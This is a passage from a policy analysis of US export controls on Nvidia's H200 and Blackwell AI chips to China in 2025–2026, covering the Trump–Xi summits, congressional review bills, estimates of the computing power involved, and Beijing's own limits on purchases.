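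A better argument for Lutnick's conclusion doesn't depend on knowing how China would respond to Blackwell. The United States allowed sales of the H20 in July 2025, Beijing discouraged them, and by December Trump was offering a much faster chip. If another refusal had brought an offer of Blackwell, Beijing could reasonably have concluded that refusing chips leads to better offers. This fits Lutnick's talk of an olive branch, since a side that has made a concession and received nothing for it has good reason to wait before making another.

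Waiting also has an advantage, since Blackwell will be easier to part with once American companies have moved on from it, and the H200 stays on offer in the meantime. But if Huang is right about CUDA, every year that Chinese developers spend with Huawei's software makes them harder to win back. Lutnick accepted the argument about dependence in 2025, so he had some reason to worry about this.

Low sales can be used to argue for either looser or stricter controls. Nvidia can take them as a sign that the offer was too weak or had too many conditions. Supporters of strict controls can argue that the offer brought in little money and created little dependence, so Washington might as well withdraw it before Beijing decides to import a large number of chips at once. Lutnick preferred to leave things as they were, whether the proposed change was to ease controls or tighten them. *Lutnick stalled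 curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) reported in November that he had also held up tighter curbs that Trump had approved.

Both sides can claim any sales figure as support, which is suspicious. Supporters of selling can call high sales a success and low sales a reason to offer more, while opponents can call high sales dangerous and low sales pointless. Neither side can learn much from the figures without saying in advance what result would change its mind, and Lutnick doesn't seem to have done this when Trump made the offer.

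### Chip controls at the three summits

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026 without reaching a public agreement to ease the chip controls.

Nvidia's supporters had some reason for hope before Trump's talks with Xi in Beijing in May. Huang was not on the original list of delegates, but he boarded Air Force One at a refuelling stop in Alaska, and people expected a breakthrough on the H200. Trump said afterwards that the chip had come up, but the deadlock continued.

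Lutnick had been asked about the September meeting in Washington. There, the two governments extended their trade truce by two months, which pushed the dispute over technology restrictions into the next round of talks, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026). They also launched a dialogue on AI, as ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) describes, and agreed to set up an AI safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The dialogue and channel gave officials a way to discuss AI's risks but did not change what Nvidia could sell.

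Holland and Brunnstrom (2026) wrote in *Trump, Xi end summit with tea, tour of US archives* that the visit left major differences over AI and trade unresolved. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Limits of Trump and Xi's Photo-Op Summit* was harsher, calling the summit a possible "new low for substance". (Its author, David Sacks, is not the former White House adviser of the same name.) As far as the public results show, Lutnick was therefore right that the summit would not ease the controls. The Chinese side may still have asked privately for them to be eased.

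By the time Trump arrived in Shenzhen on 18 November for the third meeting, Washington had tightened its controls on AI chips. On 16 November the Commerce Department restricted exports to foreign data centres that provide "significant volumes" of computing power to Chinese companies, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said of the curbs, "We just need them enforced" (Stanciuc, *Bessent on AI chip curbs*, 2026). On 17 November Nvidia told investors that it was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China but gave no reason, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

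The summit did not undo any of this. The Chinese account promised more cooperation on AI and quoted Xi as saying the two sides should manage their remaining disagreements "constructively", according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry had meanwhile threatened countermeasures over the new American rule. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Ng (2026) found that the two leaders were friendly but that their arguments over AI chips were no closer to a solution.

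In a Fox News interview broadcast before the formal talks, Trump said that he and Xi had talked about AI for a whole evening, according to Reuters' *Trump says he referred to ex-Nvidia boss Huang's situation 'briefly'* (2026). Diniar's *Bahas Peluang Ekspor Cip ke Tiongkok* (2026), an Indonesian report based on Reuters, reports that he did not want to tell companies like Nvidia that they could make chips but not sell them. He said he would let Nvidia sell Blackwell to China in two or three years, because by then the company would "have something else". ChinaTechNews.com's *Trump says Nvidia could sell Blackwell chips to China in three years* (2026) pointed out that his term ends in January 2029, so he may not be the one who decides.

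This was close to Lutnick's original idea of selling China older chips while keeping the best ones at home. Trump did not make it depend on whether China had bought the H200. If he meant what he said, he did not share Lutnick's view that China's poor response was a reason to go no further. On 1 December he was still playing down the curbs on Blackwell (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump plays down Blackwell export curbs as he backs Jensen Huang*). He and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami later that month, and the trade truce was due to expire on 10 January 2027.

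## The case for selling China no advanced AI chips

Critics in both American parties thought Trump should never have offered China the H200. In 2025 Lutnick aimed to stay one step ahead of what China could build, but the critics wanted a much bigger lead. Chris McGuire, a former US official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, wrote that American policy since 2022 had been to keep "as large of a lead as possible". On that view, whether the H200 is safe to sell depends on how much computing power China would have without it, not on whether Nvidia has a better chip.

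Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, made the case to the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 14 January 2026, the day after BIS released its rule. In *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party*, Pottinger (2026) compared the sales to giving China the technology that keeps American nuclear submarines quiet. He also warned that the sales would help subsidised Chinese companies take business from American AI developers and cloud companies.

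### China's shortage of chips

Pottinger granted that China had brilliant engineers and plenty of data and electricity, but he called its inability to make or buy enough advanced chips "the central bottleneck".

His best evidence came from Chinese developers who had spoken at Tsinghua University four days earlier. Lin Junyang of Alibaba said there was at most a 20 per cent chance that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese within five years, because of the shortage of computing power. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief scientist, said the main bottleneck was production capacity. They may have had reason to exaggerate, since a shortage is a good argument for more state support. But Nvidia's application to send Tencent 445,000 H200s suggests that the shortage was real.

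White House officials seem to have been more impressed by Huawei. Bloomberg reported that they had found its CloudMatrix 384 system performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72, which uses Blackwell chips. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China (2025), wrote to Lutnick on 12 December that Huawei's system needed more than five times as many chips to reach that performance. A million chips would fill about 2,600 of Huawei's systems or nearly 14,000 of Nvidia's, so a country short of chips gains little from matching the performance of a single Nvidia system. Moolenaar called total computing power the most decisive factor in advanced AI and said the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's. He asked Lutnick for a briefing on the evidence behind the H200 decision.

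Selling H200s could also slow the growth of computing power elsewhere. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), quotes TSMC's chief executive as saying that its advanced capacity was "about three times short" of demand. SK Hynix, the largest maker of the fast memory that AI chips use, had sold its whole output for 2026. CNAS points out that the January rule protects only American buyers from delays, not those in allied countries.

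### What the approved chips would add

The licence records make it possible to estimate how much computing power was at stake. By 11 May 2026 BIS had approved 579,868 Nvidia chips and 300,000 from AMD. If the Nvidia chips were all H200s and the AMD chips all MI325Xs, the two can be added together by TPP. An MI325X has about 1.32 times the TPP of an H200:

579,868 + (300,000 × 1.32) ≈ 976,000 H200s

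CNAS estimated that Chinese factories would produce the equivalent of 390,000 H200s in 2026, so the approved chips equal about two and a half years of Chinese output at that rate.

The 390,000 is an average of two forecasts for Huawei. The research firm SemiAnalysis expected 300,000 Ascend 910C chips. Bloomberg expected 600,000, plus 100,000 of a newer chip that CNAS assumed would be about as fast as an H200. The 910C has a TPP of 12,032, or 76 per cent of the H200's, according to *How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell*. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* gives a much higher figure, two million Huawei chips in 2026, which it calls a very aggressive assumption. The table treats all two million as 910Cs.

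| Forecast of China's output in 2026 | Equivalent in H200s | Approved chips as a multiple of it |
|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 228,000 | 4.3 |
| CNAS average | 390,000 | 2.5 |
| Bloomberg | 556,000 | 1.8 |
| CFR's aggressive case | 1,520,000 | 0.6 |

Even in the last case, the approved chips would add more than half a year's output. The comparison uses only TPP, which probably understates the H200's value for running models, because the H200 also moves data 50% faster than the 910C.

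However, AMD probably could not have shipped most of the chips BIS approved for it. CNAS estimated that AMD's total sales of the MI325X by the end of 2025 were equivalent to 97,000 H200s, with about 85 per cent sold in the United States. The rule would then let AMD send China the equivalent of about 41,000, roughly a tenth of the approved amount, unless its American sales grew a lot in 2026. Nvidia's approvals fit within its allowance, which CNAS estimated at 850,000. Applying AMD's cap reduces the total to the equivalent of about 621,000 H200s, or 1.6 times CNAS's figure for Chinese output.

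*Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, concludes that exports of 890,000 chips would raise China's total processing power by over 250 per cent relative to a projected 2026 baseline. That implies a baseline below 360,000 H200s, which looks more like a year of domestic output than everything installed in the country. China already had many chips, including American ones, so its whole stock would grow by a smaller percentage.

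Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, defended the policy on the day Pottinger testified. He called the H200 "suboptimal" and cited the 50 per cent cap as the reason "we're not opening the floodgates," according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China*. But BIS tied the cap to American purchases, and Americans had bought many H200s. CNAS's estimates suggest that sales within the cap could more than double China's supply of new chips for a year.

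In November, however, the Bernstein analyst Stacy Rasgon called H200 shipments to China "a rounding error" compared with the size of the market, as quoted in Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). That can also be true, since Nvidia sells so many more chips than Huawei. CNAS, which opposed the sales, accepted that the American lead would still widen if American computing power kept tripling every year and exports to China stayed fixed. So the approved chips would have narrowed the gap temporarily without closing it.

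Concentrating the chips in one company would have had a larger effect. IAPS calculated that 280,000 H200s would put DeepSeek level with Colossus 2, a giant data centre belonging to the American developer xAI, as it stood in March 2026. The largest approval the House committee singled out was Tencent's, for 150,000 chips.

### How civilian chips could serve the military

On 22 December 2025 two senior Democrats, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Gregory Meeks, demanded the administration's records on H200 sales. The 2018 export control law requires the Commerce Department to give licensing information on request to the senior minority member of a responsible committee, a position each of them held. According to the Office of Rep. Gregory Meeks' *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks and Warren Invoke Power Under Statute* (2025), they argued that the sales would contradict the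 law's policy of restricting exports that add significantly to another country's military potential, and they quoted the Justice Department's recent description of such chips as "integral to modern military applications". They wanted the records by 12 January, and BIS released its rule the next day.

Pottinger listed ten military uses, including nuclear weapons, cyber warfare, drones and precision strikes. He did not say how many chips each would require, and some may not require many.

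One worry is that the Chinese military would use the exported chips, either by taking delivery or by renting time on them. The January rule forbids this, but CNAS considers the condition almost unenforceable because Chinese law requires companies to assist military and security organisations. To comply, Alibaba would have to turn away a customer its government wanted it to serve, or report that customer to an American exporter.

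The military could also benefit without touching an H200, by using a model that a civilian company had trained on them. IAPS cites dozens of tenders from the People's Liberation Army (PLA) for tools built on DeepSeek's models, and procurement records in which it sought AI for command, surveillance and deepfakes. Moolenaar told Lutnick in January 2026 that Nvidia had given DeepSeek technical support on a model that the PLA went on to use, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar: Nvidia Products Used by DeepSeek, People's Liberation Army* (2026). CNAS also cites a study which found that nearly three quarters of the organisations winning several AI contracts from the PLA were civilian firms that reported no state ownership. (It adds that the Pentagon buys from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, so this is not peculiar to China.)

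Conditions on who may use a chip do little about this second route. A ban wouldn't stop it completely either, because the PLA can download a published model and run it on a modest number of Chinese chips. A ban would help to the extent that it made Chinese civilian models worse, so this part of the military argument depends on how much computing power the sales would add.

When Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, asked about nuclear weapon design and military logistics, Kratsios answered, "The Chinese already have access to chips that can work on all these." He was probably right about many individual tasks, since a weapons laboratory needs fewer chips than a company that serves hundreds of millions of users. But this weakens the administration's case for its own safeguards, because if the military needs only a few chips, a small leak from a licensed buyer would be enough.

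### Approved buyers on the Pentagon's list

BIS approved Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD to receive 272,000 chips between them, and all four are on the Defense Department's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies. Being listed does not by itself bar American companies from selling to a firm. McGuire found it "astonishing" that over 30 per cent of the chips sent to China had gone to such companies, AsiaOne reported, and he doubted that the Commerce Department had done a serious security review. However, the 30 per cent refers to approvals, and the records do not show who received chips.

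Some of the approved buyers were added to the Pentagon's list only after BIS had cleared their licences, according to a Bloomberg Law report that Inquisitr cites. But BIS approved the largest of the four quantities for Tencent, which the Pentagon had already listed in January 2025. The Defense Department also takes part in licence reviews, so it could have raised what it knew about the companies it listed later.

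The House committee added that every Nvidia and AMD application rated the risk of diversion as "low". A BIS spokesperson replied that several agencies are consulted on each decision. Nvidia said the review had taken more than half a year, which shows that officials were slow but not necessarily strict.

### Whether a ban would help Huawei

Pottinger disagreed with Nvidia's standard argument that refusing to sell chips to China only speeds up Chinese chipmaking. He thought Beijing was already going as fast as it could, and said it had set aside nearly $70 billion for the industry in December 2025, on top of an estimated $145 billion since 2014. He was happy to let China spend hundreds of billions of dollars and remain in second place. He also quoted Wei Shaojun of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, who had said that the purpose of importing technology was "to catch up better".

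The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, gives an economic reason to doubt Nvidia's claim. Huawei can't make enough chips for the Chinese market, even at its expected peak. If it sells everything it makes, H200 imports would add to China's total supply of chips without reducing Huawei's sales, so a ban wouldn't help Huawei sell more.

This argument holds as long as Huawei's output is limited by factory capacity and memory supply rather than by demand. Over several years, a ban could still give Huawei the extra revenue and help with its software that supporters of the sales want to deny it. But IFP expects Beijing to reserve part of the market for domestic chips anyway, in which case Huawei would get most of these benefits whether or not Washington allows the sales.

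Lutnick's own claim also makes the downsides of a ban look smaller. If China was hardly buying H200s, a ban would change little for Huawei. It would also take little computing power away from China, at least until Beijing changed its mind about buying them.

The most direct official assessment is a secret briefing on the effect of export controls, which the CIA and other agencies gave to two House committees in April 2026. The chairmen said afterwards that the controls had strengthened America's advantage (House Intelligence Committee, *Chairmen Crawford Mast Statement on Joint Briefing on Tech Competition with China*, 2026). They also complained of smuggling and remote access, so they evidently thought the controls had gaps.

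### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Pottinger had asked Congress to reverse the H200 decision. The main bill from the dispute, Mast's AI OVERWATCH Act, would instead let Congress review the sales. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 2 on 21 January 2026, with one member voting present.

Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* names Republicans Andy Barr and Rich McCormick as the two opponents. Neither explained his vote there, but McCormick had said a week earlier that he was glad China could buy the chips. David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, had endorsed a post saying the bill "handicaps" Trump.

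The margin overstates support for a complete ban. Meeks voted for the bill but said he would have preferred one that directly banned H200 sales. His own bill to do that had not reached a committee vote. In a party-line vote, the committee also rejected an amendment declaring that selling H200s to China endangered national security.

*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Mast, 2026), offered in June as an addition to the annual defence bill, sets out a detailed plan for Congress to review chip sales. At least 30 days before approving a licence, BIS would have to send the proposed licence to one committee in each chamber, with the buyer's name, the number of chips and the conditions. Congress could stop the sale by enacting a joint resolution within that time.

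A joint resolution needs the president's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto. Congress reviews foreign arms sales in a similar way. In 2019 Trump vetoed three resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and the Senate failed to override him. A president who wanted to sell H200s could probably block resolutions against those sales the same way, though he would have to defend each sale in public.

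The required certifications might be a bigger obstacle for BIS. It would have to certify that the government has no information that the buyer has supported China's military, even indirectly, which officials could hardly do for a company on the Pentagon's list. It would also have to certify that the sale would not harm America's lead over China in installed processing power, and almost any large sale would fail a strict reading of that requirement.

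The June text would also cancel existing licences. BIS would then have to refuse new ones until two weeks after the Commerce Department gave Congress a strategy for winning the AI race. That strategy would have to assess whether China would cut back its own chipmaking if it could buy American chips. Lutnick's hopes of "addiction" depended on the answer. The text sets no deadline for the strategy, so the department could make the freeze quite short by submitting it quickly.

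BIS would have to refuse every licence for chips with a TPP of 21,000 or more. The H200 and the MI325X fall just below that limit, as they do under the January rule. The limit would drop to 4,800 or lower for chips that first go on sale after 1 January 2026, which would stop Nvidia from designing a new chip for China with anything like the H200's speed. BIS could not change these limits until two years after the strategy.

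Darrell Issa, the Republican who voted present in January, objected that Congress "is not a good regulator". He wanted the review moved to the start of the application process, so that a manufacturer would not have chips waiting while Congress decided.

### The Chip Security Act and the defence bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast HFAC Advances Chip Security Act* covers a second bill, which would address diversion by directing the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced AI chips sold abroad.

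A chip can help prove its location by answering a signed message from a server in a known place. Signals travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond through optical fibre, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be less than about 1,000 kilometres away. This check could expose a chip that was supposed to be in Texas but ended up in Shenzhen. It is much less useful for a licensed chip in China, because it does not reveal who is using the chip.

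Both bills have since become part of the negotiations over the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reported that Senator Jim Banks got the AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's version in July. Beijing denounced the plan to add these two bills and the MATCH Act, which concerns chipmaking equipment, as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). In the US, Tiahrt (2026) argued in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* that Congress should leave out the chip measures to avoid harming the American industry.

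On 3 December Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott backed the measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval the negotiators needed. By Faisal's account, the package would ban Blackwell sales for at least 18 months, down from two years in the January bill, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The H200 could therefore still be sold with a licence. Congress had not voted on the package by 4 December, and negotiators expected to publish the text within days.

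## Beijing's case for limiting purchases of American chips

While Congress debated how to keep H200 chips out of China, Chinese officials were already blocking most of them. They do not appear to have published any rule about the chip or publicly explained why they limit it. Nearly all the details of the restrictions come from journalists' unnamed sources.

The day after Trump announced the offer, a reporter asked the Foreign Ministry whether China would allow purchases. Spokesperson Guo Jiakun said only that China favoured "mutual benefit through cooperation", according to the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on December 9, 2025* (2025). Wallstreetcn's *China has approved the import of the first batch of NVIDIA H200* (2026) reports that when another reporter asked in late January whether China had approved the first imports, Guo suggested asking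 the relevant authorities. The authorities most likely to know are the industry ministry and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's planning agency. Neither responded to questions in November, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

Chinese ministries are much more willing to talk about American controls. When Washington let the H20 back into China in July 2025, the Commerce Ministry told it to abandon "zero-sum thinking" and remove other restrictions too, according to China Daily's *China urges US to remove more trade restrictions following Nvidia chip nod* (2025). Beijing can consistently oppose export controls while blocking chips that the United States has agreed to sell if it wants to decide for itself what Chinese companies may buy.

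### How Beijing controls purchases

The restrictions began before the H200 offer. In the summer of 2025, Chinese officials sent companies notices discouraging them from using the H20, especially for government or national security work, according to Bloomberg's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). PC Gamer's *Raising a digital digit to Nvidia* reports that in August officials were telling data-centre operators to get at least half their chips from Chinese makers.

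By November officials had imposed stricter rules on data centres that receive state money. New ones could use only Chinese AI chips, and any less than 30 per cent complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, according to Free Malaysia Today's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025). Officials would decide case by case on projects that were further along. Data-centre projects in China had attracted $100 billion of state funding since 2021, so the order could have affected many of them. But it did not cover data centres that Alibaba or ByteDance paid for entirely themselves.

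The H200 offer therefore required a separate decision. On 10 December, two days after Trump's announcement, officials called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent to ask how many of the chips they would want, according to Tom's Hardware's *China holds 'emergency meetings' to discuss Nvidia H200 purchases*. On 13 January, the day BIS released its rule, officials summoned technology companies and told them not to buy the H200 unless they had to. That week the customs authorities told customs agents, who handle importers' paperwork, that the chip was not allowed into China. The Standard's *China's customs agents told Nvidia's H200 chips are not permitted, sources say* quotes a person briefed on the matter who called this "basically a ban for now". Research with universities was one possible exception, according to HotHardware's *China Allegedy Issues De Facto Ban On NVIDIA H200 AI Chip Imports*.

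Later that month, while Huang was visiting China, the government approved purchases by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, which totaled more than 400,000 chips according to a report carried by LexisNexis. Officials had also discussed making companies buy Chinese chips in a set ratio to H200s, according to The Standard's *China gives nod to ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to buy Nvidia's H200*. But none of the H200s had arrived by mid-May, so the approval alone was evidently not enough to get them delivered.

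By August the NDRC was deciding on every purchase case by case, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) reported that a company has to explain why it needs Nvidia's chip instead of a Chinese one. BIS also reviews applications case by case, but it considers whether a sale is safe for the United States. Seeking both approvals is awkward for a company because its best argument to the NDRC, that no Chinese chip can do the job, is also the American critics' argument against selling.

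In July officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training. The total might be less than 200,000, and officials wanted the companies to favour Chinese chips for inference, AsiaOne reported, citing The Information.

### The Hong Kong requirement

Beijing also wanted companies to keep most of their licensed H200s outside the mainland and directed them to Hong Kong. Hong Kong is outside the mainland's customs border, but American export rules have treated it as part of China since 2020. A Chinese company can therefore install the chips there without importing them into the mainland, and its engineers in Beijing or Shenzhen can use them over a network.

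Hong Kong does not have enough data-centre capacity for this. TechRepublic's *ByteDance, Tencent Receive 20,000 Nvidia H200 Shipments Under Relaxed Beijing Rules* (2026) puts its installed capacity at about 581 megawatts. Nvidia's own server with eight H200s draws up to 10.2 kilowatts. The Financial Times reported that each company's American allowance was up to 100,000 chips, although BIS's records show 150,000 for Tencent. At the lower figure, one company would need 12,500 servers:

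12,500 × 10.2 kilowatts ≈ 128 megawatts

That is more than a fifth of Hong Kong's total capacity, much of which is presumably already used by banks and other customers. AsiaOne's sources said about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong in November. Running them all would take about 765 megawatts, not counting cooling, which is more than the city's total capacity.

The requirement is meant to support Chinese chipmakers, according to The Asia Business Daily's *China Allows Import of Nvidia H200 Chips to Mainland*. It is not obvious how, since engineers who train a model remotely in Hong Kong are still not training it on Huawei's chips. The power shortage may be part of the answer, because it lets Beijing approve a large purchase while limiting how many of the chips anyone can use, though officials may simply have underestimated the shortage.

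### Alleged security risks

Chinese officials have publicly given one specific reason for distrusting Nvidia's chips, but it concerned the H20. On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Nvidia said it would resume sales, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), summoned the company to explain the chip's alleged "backdoor" risks and submit evidence. A backdoor is a hidden way for an outsider to access or control a system.

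The CAC pointed to calls by American lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips. It also said that American experts had described the technology for tracking Nvidia's chips and shutting them down remotely as mature, according to China Daily's *China's cyberspace body summons Nvidia for H20 chip security risks* (2025). Trivium China's *CAC targets Nvidia’s H20 chip over “backdoor” concerns* (2025) noted that Congressman Bill Foster had proposed a bill in May requiring tracking functions. But a proposal to add tracking to future chips is not evidence that the H20 already had it. Qian's *Nvidia Says Its Chips Have No Backdoor Security Risks Amid Chinese Concerns* (2025) reported that Nvidia denied its products had any backdoor allowing remote access or control.

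The worry is easier to understand now that Congress is close to requiring location checks, since Chinese officials might reasonably ask what else an American manufacturer could add to its chips. They may also dislike having every H200 go through an American laboratory before delivery.

Even so, security concerns don't explain the restrictions very well. They fit the 2025 notices, which were strictest about government work. But in July 2026 officials were willing to let leading companies use H200s for training, and wanted Chinese chips used for inference. If officials seriously suspected a backdoor, they probably would not have reserved Nvidia's chips for training the country's most advanced models.

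### A supplier that Washington can cut off

*Ball game’s over* (2026), a commentary from the Brookings think tank, argues that Washington's reversals over the H20 in 2025 led Chinese officials to decide against relying on the H200, because Washington might cut it off too if Chinese companies used it to build competitive models. This is Brookings' interpretation, and the commentary does not quote any officials giving this reason.

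The Commerce Ministry has come fairly close to making this case in public. In June 2026 its spokesperson, He Yongqian, said that repeated American controls were destabilising the global chip supply chain, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). The complaint was about controls in general and did not explain limits on H200 purchases.

After a new American ban, a company could keep using the H200s it had already installed. But it could not easily add more, and to expand it would have to adapt its software to Chinese chips. The June version of the AI OVERWATCH Act has since given Beijing more reason to worry. It would cancel existing licences, so a Chinese company could plan a data centre around H200s and then lose the rest of its order.

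Distrust of American supply does not by itself explain why officials held the H200 back, since a company that expects a ban next year might buy as many chips as it can this year. The decision makes more sense given that officials also wanted to build up Chinese alternatives, because engineers with a large stock of H200s would keep writing software for Nvidia's chips.

### Objections to the American terms

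Chinese ministries do not seem to have publicly criticised the 25 per cent payment or any particular condition of the H200 licences, but their general complaints fit some of the conditions. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that on 17 November Guo accused the United States of "long-arm jurisdiction", which means applying its own law to conduct in other countries. He was talking about the new rule on data centres abroad, but the H200 licences have a similar effect inside China, because a Chinese company has to screen its customers to satisfy an American agency.

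That month, a reporter asked another Foreign Ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, about Northwestern Polytechnical University, a state university that had reportedly bought several H200s despite American controls. Mao said she was not aware of the case, but she objected to "discriminatory lists", as quoted in Global Times' *China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions* (2026).

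Beijing may also have held back purchases to get better terms, a possibility HotHardware raised in January. If so, it had little success with Lutnick, who took the lack of sales as a reason to offer nothing more.

### Keeping customers for Chinese chips

Most outside explanations focus on China's own chipmakers. Lutnick gave this explanation in April, and Reuters likewise says that Beijing restricted imports to reduce its dependence on American technology. The best evidence for it is that officials ordered state-funded data centres to use Chinese chips, not just to avoid a particular American one.

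Brookings compares the policy to China's treatment of payment cards. In the early 2000s China kept Visa and Mastercard out of domestic payments, and shops had to put up with less reliable service from China's own network, UnionPay, while it improved. China lost a World Trade Organization case over this in 2012, but Mastercard did not process its first domestic payment there until 2024, and Visa was still waiting for a licence in 2026.

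This shows that Beijing can tolerate a worse product for a long time, but chips may be a harder case. Huawei has to catch up with Nvidia, which releases much faster chips every year or two. Huawei also needs scarce factory capacity to serve more customers, which UnionPay did not. If Huawei already sells every chip it can make, as the Institute for Progress argued, keeping out H200s does not bring it many extra sales.

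Paul Triolo, an analyst whom Brookings quotes, argues that large H200 purchases would weaken the incentive for Chinese cloud companies to adapt their software to Chinese chips. Lutnick cited the same effect in his argument about "addiction," but as a reason to sell the chips. If Triolo is right, reserving H200s for training seems a sensible compromise, because Chinese chipmakers would keep the large market for running finished models, which their chips can already do.

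Brookings also thinks that Beijing cares more about spreading AI through the economy than about having the best model. That would make it easier for Beijing to accept a lag of a few months, but not a shortage of chips, because running AI in every factory and office takes an enormous amount of computing power for inference.

### What the companies wanted

ByteDance and Alibaba contacted Nvidia about buying H200s soon after Trump's announcement. Many Chinese companies were eager to place large orders if their government agreed, according to two sources cited in TechNode's *Nvidia's H200 wins approval but its entry into China remains uncertain* (2025). AsiaOne reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent later ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, with a combined list price of over $35 billion. These cards are less powerful than the H200 and comply with American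 export rules.

Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent have a reason to prefer Nvidia that their government does not share. Huawei competes with them in cloud computing and AI, so buying its chips means paying a rival and depending on it for supplies. According to Brookings, some of them are designing their own chips partly to avoid this. They might therefore support using Chinese chips but still resist a policy that mainly helps Huawei.

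Lutnick's phrase "the Chinese" covered both these companies and the officials holding them back. The Hong Kong requirement shows how much their aims differed. According to TechRepublic, one source told the Financial Times that the requirement left the companies in "a dilemma" because they all needed the chips but had trouble using them in Hong Kong.

### The cost to Chinese AI developers

Officials seem to have concluded by the summer of 2026 that the restrictions were doing too much harm. Liu reports in *China Plans to Let Top AI Firms Buy Limited Amount of Nvidia* that they planned to approve some H200 purchases to offset a shortage of AI chips. Analysts told Feng that the aim was to "temporarily ease the frontier training bottleneck" while Chinese chipmakers caught up. The Asia Business Daily similarly reports, citing the Financial Times' sources, that officials wanted the main Chinese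 developers to be able to keep building advanced models.

ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s by August, a tenth of the American allowance the Financial Times reported. By the rough calculation used earlier, that many chips could train a 100-billion-parameter model in about 17 days. A training run needing ten times as much calculation would take them nearly six months, while 100,000 H200s could finish it in about 17 days if they worked together equally well. The companies have other chips, so the real delay would be shorter, but a developer that can finish a large run in weeks can try many more ideas in a year.

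It is harder to say how much Beijing's limits have set back Chinese models. Brookings says the models are months behind the best American ones, but it blames American export controls, which had limited China's computing power for years before Beijing began blocking H200s. TechRepublic wrote in August that new models from Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek had narrowed the gap. Chinese developers evidently made progress despite Beijing's limits, although they might have made more with the chips.

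Prices also point to a shortage. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, according to one of AsiaOne's sources. The price rose even though Washington lifted its ban on H200 sales to China during that year. Growing demand for AI and a worldwide shortage of memory chips probably explain some of the increase. But hundreds of thousands of H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, and Beijing could almost certainly have brought the price down by letting them in.

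## Whether China refused the offer

By the time Lutnick said that the Chinese "haven't really taken it up", Chinese companies had bought only a small part of the H200s that BIS had licensed. They bought many more in the quarter in which he spoke, but Nvidia then stopped shipping.

| Date in 2026 | H200 sales to China |
|---|---|
| February | US officials report no sales |
| April | Lutnick tells a Senate committee that the Chinese "have not bought any as of today" |
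| 11 May | All approved licences still stand at "Approved, not shipped" |
| 14 July | Under Secretary of Commerce Jeffrey Kessler calls exports "minimal" |
| 26 July | Nvidia's financial quarter ends, with a small amount of H200 sales to China |
| August | The Financial Times reports that ByteDance and Tencent have each received about 10,000 H200s |
| 2 September | Lutnick speaks in Chapel Hill |
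| 25 October | Nvidia's next quarter ends, with $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China |
| 17 November | Nvidia says it is no longer shipping |

The first licensed chips therefore seem to have shipped between mid-May and late July. Kessler's word "minimal" fits that, since it suggests a few exports rather than none. He reports to Lutnick, so the Commerce Department apparently knew of some sales seven weeks before the press conference.

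### What Nvidia had already told investors

The best evidence from before Lutnick's remarks is Nvidia's report for the quarter that ended on 26 July, which the company filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 August, a week before he spoke. Investors can sue a company that misleads them in a filing, so the report is more reliable than most of the other evidence on deliveries, which comes from journalists' unnamed sources.

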